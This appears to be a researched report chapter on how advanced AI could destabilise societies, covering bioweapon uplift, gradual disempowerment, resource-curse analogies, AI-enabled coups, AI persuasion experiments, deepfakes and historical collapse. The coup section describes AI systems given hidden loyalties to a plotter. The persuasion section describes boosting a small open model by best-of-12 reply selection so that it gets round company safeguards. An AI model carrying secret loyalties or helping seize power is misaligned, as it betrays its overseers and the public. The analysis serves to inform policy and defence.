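In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that AI's most worrying effect on national security would be helping individuals and small groups obtain weapons that can kill very large numbers of people. Governments have reasons not to use such weapons that a small group may not share, including fear of retaliation and, if the weapon is a contagious disease, the danger to their own people.

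The danger comes from people who both want to cause such harm and are able to. Suppose one person in 10 million would try, which is 800 people worldwide. If one person in 1,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to intent, then on average fewer than one of those 800 would have it. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in 100, the average would be eight.

Lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to a large biological or chemical attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway initially killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Fearon notes that producing and delivering a weapon on a large scale is a separate problem from learning how to make it, and gives the authorities more chances to notice. He worries most about diseases that would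 spread by themselves, because they would require much less production and delivery. AI could also increase the risk of laboratory accidents.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. Its 153 participants attempted tasks representing skills that could be misused. All had the internet, and some could also use language models. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without, so AI made no clear difference to the main result.

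The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit. It did not test the stronger models of 2026, or people with prior training, who may gain more from expert advice.

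Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data they use to train a model. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight models that analyse proteins, but that further training might undo it. Fearon hopes governments will cooperate on biological weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because no government gains from terrorists having such weapons. Limits would be harder to enforce than those on nuclear weapons, because the same biology is used to make vaccines and medicines.

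Unlike the blackout and the computer failures, a severe epidemic would keep engineers, drivers and hospital staff at home, so every other failure would take longer to fix. In the cascade model, doubling repair times would raise an R of 0.45 to 0.9 and increase the expected total number of failures from 1.8 to 10.

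## Governments that depend less on their people

Governments depend on workers such as engineers, drivers and hospital staff, which gives those workers some power over them. A government that mistreats its people may face strikes, unpaid taxes, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Advanced AI could reduce that power by doing people's work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets could then stop serving people even if no AI system turned against its owner. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a country that gets its income from AI to one that gets its income from oil. A neglected public might rebel, or the services that keep people alive might decay until society collapsed.

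### How the incentive would weaken

The two works share most of their argument:

1. Governments need people to do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. A state that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants motivated soldiers has a reason to grant them political rights.
2. AI does the same work better or more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind rivals that automate.
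3. Profits from AI replace wages as the main source of income and tax revenue.
4. Educating people no longer pays, and automated police and armies make a revolt less of a threat.
5. Institutions keep their form but stop responding. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. People might also speed up the change by not training for jobs they expect AI to take.

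Drago and Laine mainly fear that a few people would control AI and neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think those few could lose control too, because they would hand decisions to systems too fast and complex to oversee. People might still live comfortably but have little influence over anything important. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and many people could not afford necessities even though their country was rich by economic measures.

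The transition to a government that depends less on its people could be more dangerous than the end result. Citizens who expect automation to strip them of power face the same commitment problem as the declining state in Powell's model. The government can offer them a share of the wealth from AI, but they can't hold it to that offer once it no longer needs them. Some might therefore rebel while the army still consists of people like themselves. However, millions of citizens find it much harder to act together than a government does, and they may not notice a slow loss of power until it is too late to resist.

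### What happens to the tax base

Take an economy that produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages, roughly the American share for the past century. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If AI cuts the wage share to 20 percent, the result depends on growth:

| | Before AI | AI, no growth | AI, output doubles |
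|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 18 | 36 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% | 33% |

Without growth, the government loses a quarter of its revenue. If output doubles, it has 50% more to spend, but workers still provide only a third of its revenue.

Suppose a training programme costs 1.5 a year and raises wages by 10 percent. Before AI, it brings in 1.8 in extra tax, so it pays for itself. After AI, it brings in 0.6 without growth and 1.2 if output doubles, so a government that cared only about its budget would close it in both cases.

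*The Intelligence Curse* suggests tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil. But Norway gets about 30 percent from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and the two treat their people very differently. Revenue sources can indicate that a government has less need of its citizens, but not how it will respond.

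### Oil and dictatorship

Scholars call the troubles of countries rich in oil or minerals the resource curse. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. No country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

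The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is weaker. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI follows this pattern, it will do more to preserve today's dictatorships, perhaps for a very long time, than to bring down old democracies.

Ross notes that researchers also disagree about why oil has this effect, so the tax explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000.

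The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. A ruler who fears a popular revolt spends money to prevent one, even when he doesn't need his subjects' taxes. Automating police and armies is therefore a greater worry than the change in the tax base. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the fear that made Oman's rulers generous.

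Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. Geologists found diamonds there a year later, and the government spent much of the income on schools, roads and clinics. One party won every election for 58 years, but when it lost in 2024, the president conceded and left office. Botswana still has very high inequality, and its diamonds lie in deep mines that rebels could not easily work. A country does not need to be rich to handle such wealth well, but both Norway and Botswana had working institutions before the money arrived.

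### Oil and civil war

Oil could also cause fighting by making control of the government more valuable. Lei and Michaels (2014), in *Do giant oilfield discoveries fuel internal armed conflicts?*, studied giant oilfield discoveries since 1946. The timing of these discoveries is mostly luck, which makes it easier to separate their effects from a country's other problems. After a discovery, armed conflict within the country became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely. Their earlier VoxEU article, *Do giant oil field discoveries fuel internal armed conflicts?*, put the usual chance at about 10 percent and reported no significant effect in countries with no civil conflict or coup in the previous decade. Most residents gained little or nothing from the oil.

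Cotet and Tsui (2013) reached a different result in *Oil and Conflict*. They found that countries with more oil have more civil wars, but that the link disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time. They also used the element of luck in oil exploration to test whether discoveries cause political violence, and found little robust evidence that they do. Discoveries did raise military spending in nondemocratic countries.

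The oil's location may explain some of this disagreement. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) used data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 and found no significant effect of oil wealth on average. But higher oil prices made conflict more likely to escalate in countries with mostly onshore fields and less likely to in those with mostly offshore fields. Rebels can steal from a pipeline on land, while income from a rig at sea goes almost entirely to the government. In 1999, Angola's government used its growing offshore income to buy weapons and launch an offensive that broke the main rebel army.

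A data centre is more like an offshore rig, because rebels could bomb it but would struggle to run it and collect the profits. AI income might therefore help governments win or deter civil wars, while also making those governments harder to remove. Stolen models would weaken this advantage, since rebels could copy software much more easily than they could move an oil field.

Wages also affect the risk of conflict. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that violence in Colombia rose when oil prices rose but fell when coffee prices rose. Coffee needs many workers, so a higher price raised wages and gave people a better alternative to joining an armed group. AI, like oil, can create great wealth with few workers, and it could also replace teachers, clerks and soldiers, which oil has never been able to do.

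### Lost work and unrest

In 1830, farm workers across southern and eastern England burned barns and smashed threshing machines. The machines separated grain from straw, a job that had given labourers much of their winter work. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to work out which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were much more likely there. To test whether the machines were a cause, they looked at soil and found that unrest was also more likely where it suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful.

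The riots did not come close to bringing down the government, which hanged 19 rioters and transported about 500 to Australia. But they frightened people who could vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that candidates who favoured extending the vote did better in places near the riots. Parliament passed a major electoral reform in 1832. Unrest can thus lead to a settlement instead of a war, provided the people in power have something to fear.

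Industrial robots have had milder political effects. In 13 western European countries, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that people whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. Voting for a radical party is a peaceful way to demand change, though such a party might weaken the courts or elections once in power. The Great Depression led to both outcomes. At its worst, about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German workers were unemployed. Americans elected a new president, while Germany's democracy gave way to Hitler.

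Studies published in 2025 showed no general job losses from AI. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations.

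Young people may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this drop. The finding fits a prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off more senior people. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies could explain part of the drop.

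All three studies cover AI systems weaker than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about what happens once AI can do most of a job. They do weaken the claim that AI had already produced a large class of unemployed people ready to revolt. A gap that affects young graduates still deserves attention, because they often have the time and skills to organise a protest movement.

### When a coup needs few people

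A person who wants to seize power illegally normally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back from using force, lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is about 12 percent. If AI takes over most of their work and the plotter needs only two people, the chance rises to 81 percent.

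Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems that remain when the government adopts them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or company control the most capable systems. These measures would be hardest to apply in a secret military project, where fewer outsiders could check the systems.

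A seizure of power may involve little fighting if it succeeds at once. The risk of civil war is greatest when it succeeds only in part. In July 1936, Spanish generals rose against the elected government but failed to take Madrid and Barcelona. The army and police split, and the war that followed lasted nearly three years and killed several hundred thousand people. Sudan's current war is between two forces whose leaders seized power together in 2021.

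Most coups end quickly because soldiers do not want to fight each other. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers try to join whichever side they expect to win, so one side's support soon collapses. Automated forces would not switch sides unless someone changed their instructions. If a president controlled half of a country's drones and a rival general controlled the rest, both might fight on, since neither would depend on soldiers who were reluctant to fight each other. Dividing control of military AI among several institutions therefore makes a coup harder but could make a failed one bloodier. Dividing control is probably still worthwhile, because it gives a plotter a strong reason not to try.

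### Taxes, growth and consent

Voters could respond to falling wages by taxing capital. In the earlier example without growth, raising the tax on capital income from 15 to 22.5 percent would restore all the lost revenue. Even if output doubled, workers' after-tax income would fall from 42 to 28, but a capital tax of 16.25 percent would then cover the government's previous spending and a transfer that made up the whole difference. Growth on this scale would make the transfers easy to afford, so the main question is whether governments would keep paying them.

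Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments have less power to bargain with the government, because it could threaten to withhold their income. Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that dependence must weaken people in this way. They rely heavily on public money and do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But pensioners also have children and friends who work and pay taxes, and nobody has seen what happens to a democracy when most voters depend on the state.

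A country that taxed AI companies heavily might also lose them to a rival. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, which would limit this kind of competition. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, rejected the deal in January 2025.

The change may also be slow or incomplete. According to FAS's summary, people who see AI as a "normal technology" expect it to spread gradually as institutions adapt, much as electricity did. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A war over Taiwan's chip factories or a long pause after an accident could interrupt it. Slow adoption would give workers time to retrain and voters time to change the law. But it would not remove the incentives that Kulveit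 and colleagues describe, and people might never become alarmed enough to stop a loss of influence spread over 40 years.

Even dictators usually want people to accept their right to rule, since constant force is expensive and officials may turn against a hated leader. This gives people some protection, but it would weaken just when they needed it more, because automation lowers the cost of force and AI propaganda could make acceptance easier to manufacture. Divisions among the powerful may protect people for longer, since company owners, generals and politicians will want courts and laws to protect them from each other. However, rivalry within an elite has also helped to destroy states.

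Some governments might try to give citizens a claim on AI wealth while citizens still have the power to demand one. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payments are very popular, but in 2016 the governor cut them by about half to help close a budget gap. Alaska's politicians have argued about their size ever since.

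## Persuasion, fabrication and the loss of shared facts

Citizens who want to keep their share of power, or settle their disputes peacefully, need to agree on some basic facts, such as who won an election. AI could weaken that agreement in four steps:

1. Someone uses AI to spread false or carefully aimed messages.
2. People believe false claims, or stop trusting true ones.
3. Many of them reject election results, court rulings or official warnings.
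4. Some turn to violence, or public institutions stop working.

AI makes false messages cheaper to produce, and experiments show that it can change people's opinions. But most of the evidence about rejected election results and violence comes from events in which AI played little part. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 US presidential election, he falsely claimed that fraud had decided it. Dozens of courts ruled against him or his allies, yet most Republicans doubted the result, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol. Congress confirmed the result within a day. The claim spread largely because Trump kept repeating it, and no fake account has the influence of a president with millions of followers.

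### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the shift. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked much better, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate.

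The researchers also took a small model that anyone can download and made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o. At each turn it wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. Safeguards at the leading companies would therefore not stop a determined propagandist.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments covered British political issues. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the best human persuaders, apart from the ordinary members of the public, could win up to £1,000. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

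| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

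In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who chatted about a neutral topic, while those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would choose to discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes.

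*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported less dramatic results. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Across the studies, tailoring adds little, but findings differ on whether conversation makes a message more persuasive.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments with chatbots before elections. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her, and that voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about ten points. These points measure how people rated candidates, not how they voted. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

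The effect on an election could be much smaller than the effect in an experiment. As a rough calculation, if a campaign persuaded 5 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and the lasting effect averaged 1.9 points among them, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. That could matter in a very close race, but the other side could use the same tool.

No one has shown that AI content changed the winner of a national election between 2024 and 2026, though a small effect would be very hard to detect. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes calls that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024 in a fake version of President Biden's voice. Biden still won the state's primary. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI content had changed the results of the 2024 British, French or European Parliament elections.

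Suspected manipulation can disrupt an election even when its effect is unknown, as happened in Romania. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court cancelled the presidential election after a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, won the first round. Intelligence reports had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, but they did not establish how many votes it had won or that AI was essential to it. Many of his supporters saw the cancellation as the real attack on democracy, but Romania held a new election in May 2025 and the winner took office.

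In the United States, spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from $50,000 in the 2024 campaign (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?*, 2026) to at least $187 million in the 2026 midterms. More than 90 percent of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost (KPBS, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). Campaign strategists thought the advertisements had swayed few voters, but this view is not based on a measurement, and the candidates might have done even worse without the advertisements.

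General suspicion may do more harm than any one advertisement. KPBS cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans worried that misleading deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) had affected the midterms. That worry gives losing candidates an excuse. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a research institute at New York University, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it related to AI. If experienced officials resign, their replacements may make more mistakes, which would create more suspicion.

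### Coordinated AI accounts

People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, so a fake crowd might persuade them when a single message would not. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate towards a goal, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts were often easy to detect because they posted the same text. A swarm could vary its language, join many communities and make it look as if people who usually disagree have reached the same view.

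Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could spread doubt about courts and election commissions until the public accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing a vote. They do not claim that this has happened. Many current operations are not swarms, because people still direct the fake accounts. According to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets.

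Experiments support parts of the argument. Tianqi Song and colleagues found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent making the same points did. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) paid small groups to agree on a name for a face, then added people who insisted on a different name. The whole group tended to switch once these people made up about a quarter of it. People probably care much less about a face's name than about politics or religion.

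The closest test in real conditions was unethical. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft paper that the AI changed minds three to six times as often as people did. However, users of that forum are unusually open to persuasion, and nobody had peer-reviewed the draft. The researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

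Influence operations also have trouble reaching many people. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes it cheaper to run more accounts, but they still have to compete for attention.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

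*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing reports of real scandals as false or fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw the reports, and some then saw the politician's denial. When the report was in writing, the denial raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but clear gain. In one experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no denial believed the scandal, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw one.

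In experiments that Schiff and colleagues ran in 2021 and 2022, falsely claiming that evidence was fake mostly failed when participants had watched a video, and it did not reduce their general trust in the media. It was also not significantly more effective than a plain denial, so the fear of fakes may add little to the old tactic of denying everything. AI video was far less realistic then, so the result for video may no longer hold.

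*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a matter of probability. If 10 real recordings and one convincing fake embarrass politicians each year, a given recording has a 9 percent chance of being fake. If AI raises the number of fakes to 10, the chance is 50 percent, and an honest viewer has good reason to hesitate before believing the recording.

Cameras can help by adding a digital signature that forgers cannot copy. Suppose 10 of 20 recordings are real, and 8 of the real ones are signed. Nobody can plausibly deny those 8, but 10 of the 12 unsigned recordings are fake, so the two real ones become much easier to dismiss. Those two might come from a witness to a massacre whose old phone cannot add signatures.

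In July 2023, during Sudan's war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that his opponents had used AI to fake a recording of him, but investigations found it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found less trust and more uncertainty in public reactions to his post than in reactions to a post involving a real deepfake. Some people mocked his excuse, saying he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

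*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander accused of war crimes could use the same defence, claiming that AI had cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. The claim could help him even if the judges eventually rejected it. If victims lose faith in the courts, some may look for revenge instead.

### Fabricated evidence in an international crisis

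Manipulated evidence has helped start a war before. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it sounded insulting, then released it to the press. France declared war six days later. Both governments already had reasons to fight, but the telegram angered the public in both countries. In the bargaining model, anger like this can make a leader demand more than the other side will concede.

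Fabricated stories can fool officials too. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read one in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Israel said the story was false, and the matter ended there. A fake would be more dangerous during a fast-moving crisis, especially if it seemed to confirm a false nuclear warning.

Not every fake has serious consequences. In 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman posted a fake image of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat. Australia's prime minister demanded an apology (*The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures*, 2020), but the dispute remained diplomatic. Governments can also check a video more easily than the public can, because they have satellites, spies and direct contact with each other.

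Doubt about real evidence can be dangerous too. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after claims that a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill, was a deepfake. The president later confirmed the video was real, according to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021). His long absence had already raised doubts about whether he could govern, so the video was at most one cause. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites. If others no longer trust real photographs like these, a government may find it harder to win support for a peaceful response.

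### Radio, printing and violence

The best evidence that media can increase mass violence comes from Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compares villages that received the signal with villages where hills blocked it, and attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, to the broadcasts. Part of the effect came from militia violence spreading to neighbouring villages.

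The comparison makes it plausible that the station caused some of the participation, but it also implies that about 90 percent would have happened without it. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, found that pressure from other people mattered more than radio. The government and its militias had organised the killing, and a propagandist with a chatbot would not have such support.

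In Germany, the effect of radio depended on who controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and colleagues, uses differences in radio access to estimate its effects. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio helped his party. Antisemitic broadcasts later led more people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had been weak. Radio did not put Hitler in office, but this is fairly strong evidence that it helped the Nazis consolidate power.

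The case that printing caused Europe's religious wars is weaker. Jared Rubin, in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), estimated that a city with a printing press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where European printing with movable type began, to help separate the effect of the press from other causes. But Rubin was explaining the spread of Protestantism, not the outbreak of wars. Rulers' ambitions and disputes over succession also drove those wars, and many places with printing presses stayed at peace for decades.

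Radio has also helped to reduce violence. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes (2020) found that broadcasts urging members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a central African rebel group, to go home increased defections and reduced deaths.

### Limits on misinformation and help with agreement

Most people see little fake news. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that demand is the main limit on how much misinformation people consume, because those who want it can already find plenty. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will deceive whole nations, but a small minority can start a riot. In the summer of 2024, false rumours about the man who had killed three girls in Southport, England, helped set off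 riots in many British towns, and the police took about a week to regain control.

AI can also help people find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement its members might all accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express their views, although neither changed position on the issue.

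Getting people to take part may be harder. In a 2025 survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that Germans were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. Those who distrust AI most might therefore stay away, and a compromise reached without them may not last.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that a short conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But as Hackenburg and colleagues note, later work by Costello and others found that AI can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs. Propagandists can use AI without their audience's consent, whereas AI mediation works only if both sides agree to it.

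## How past societies collapsed and recovered

History can help show whether pressures that AI might add, such as lost wages, distrust and failing services, cause societies to collapse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) distinguishes several kinds of collapse. A state collapses when its central government falls apart, as Somalia's did in 1991. An economy can collapse, as in the Great Depression, and so can a population if a large share of people die. In a societal collapse, all three happen together.

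### Complexity that stops paying

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and technology. People try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later one tends to bring less benefit for the resources it uses. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) defines collapse as a rapid loss of this complexity.

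Suppose each new layer of government costs 10 a year:

| Layers | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 62 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 73 | 50 | 23 |

The fourth layer uses 10 units and adds only 8, so a society that keeps adding layers has less to spare when a drought or an invasion comes.

Tainter's main example is Rome. In 64 CE the emperor Nero began putting less silver in the coins to pay for war and rebuilding, and two centuries later they were worthless. Diocletian and Constantine then doubled the army and raised taxes to pay for it. Peasants abandoned their land, and the western government came to rely on Germanic troops. When it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy in 476.

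The eastern half of the empire, usually called the Byzantine Empire, later recovered by becoming simpler. After losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, it paid soldiers less, gave them land to live on, and merged civil government into the army. After 840 it nearly doubled in size. But the east had shared Diocletian's expensive system and still survived the fifth century, so complexity cannot fully explain the fall of the west. The east was richer and easier to defend.

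Tainter's modern evidence is weaker. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and finds that the result fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. Yet life expectancy rose by more than ten years over that period, and many would think the extra years worth the money. The Niskanen Center's *The possible relevance of Joseph Tainter* objects that his model depends heavily on premodern conditions, because ancient states could get new wealth mainly by conquest. Tainter himself accepts that new energy sources can support more complexity, as coal and oil did in Europe.

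AI could also lower the cost of complexity. If it halved the cost of each layer in the table, the best number of layers would rise from three to four, and the net benefit from 32 to 50. If the AI then failed and people could take over at the old cost, the net benefit would fall to 30, slightly less than before AI. But if nobody remembered how to do the work and each layer cost 20, the society would lose 10 a year. The gain is therefore much safer if a government keeps people who can run essential services without AI.

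AI could also add to an arms race, which Tainter calls the classic example of declining returns. Several European states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700 but gained little lasting advantage, because their rivals did the same. Companies and governments that buy ever better AI to defend against each other's AI could end up in a similar position.

### Hardship, ambition and debt

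Peter Turchin, who uses mathematics to study history, explains unrest with a political stress index based on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone. The index multiplies three quantities:

- Mass mobilisation potential is the readiness of ordinary people to protest or rebel. It rises when wages fall behind the rest of the economy and cities fill with young people.
- Elite mobilisation potential rises when too many educated or wealthy people compete for too few positions of power.
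- State fiscal distress combines government debt with public distrust of the government.

Suppose AI lowers wages, which raises the first factor by 40 percent; leaves graduates competing for fewer professional jobs, which raises the second by 30 percent; and reduces tax revenue, which raises the third by 20 percent. The average rise is only 30 percent, but the index more than doubles (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18). The factors are multiplied because angry crowds without leaders, or ambitious leaders without followers, rarely overthrow a government that can pay its soldiers.

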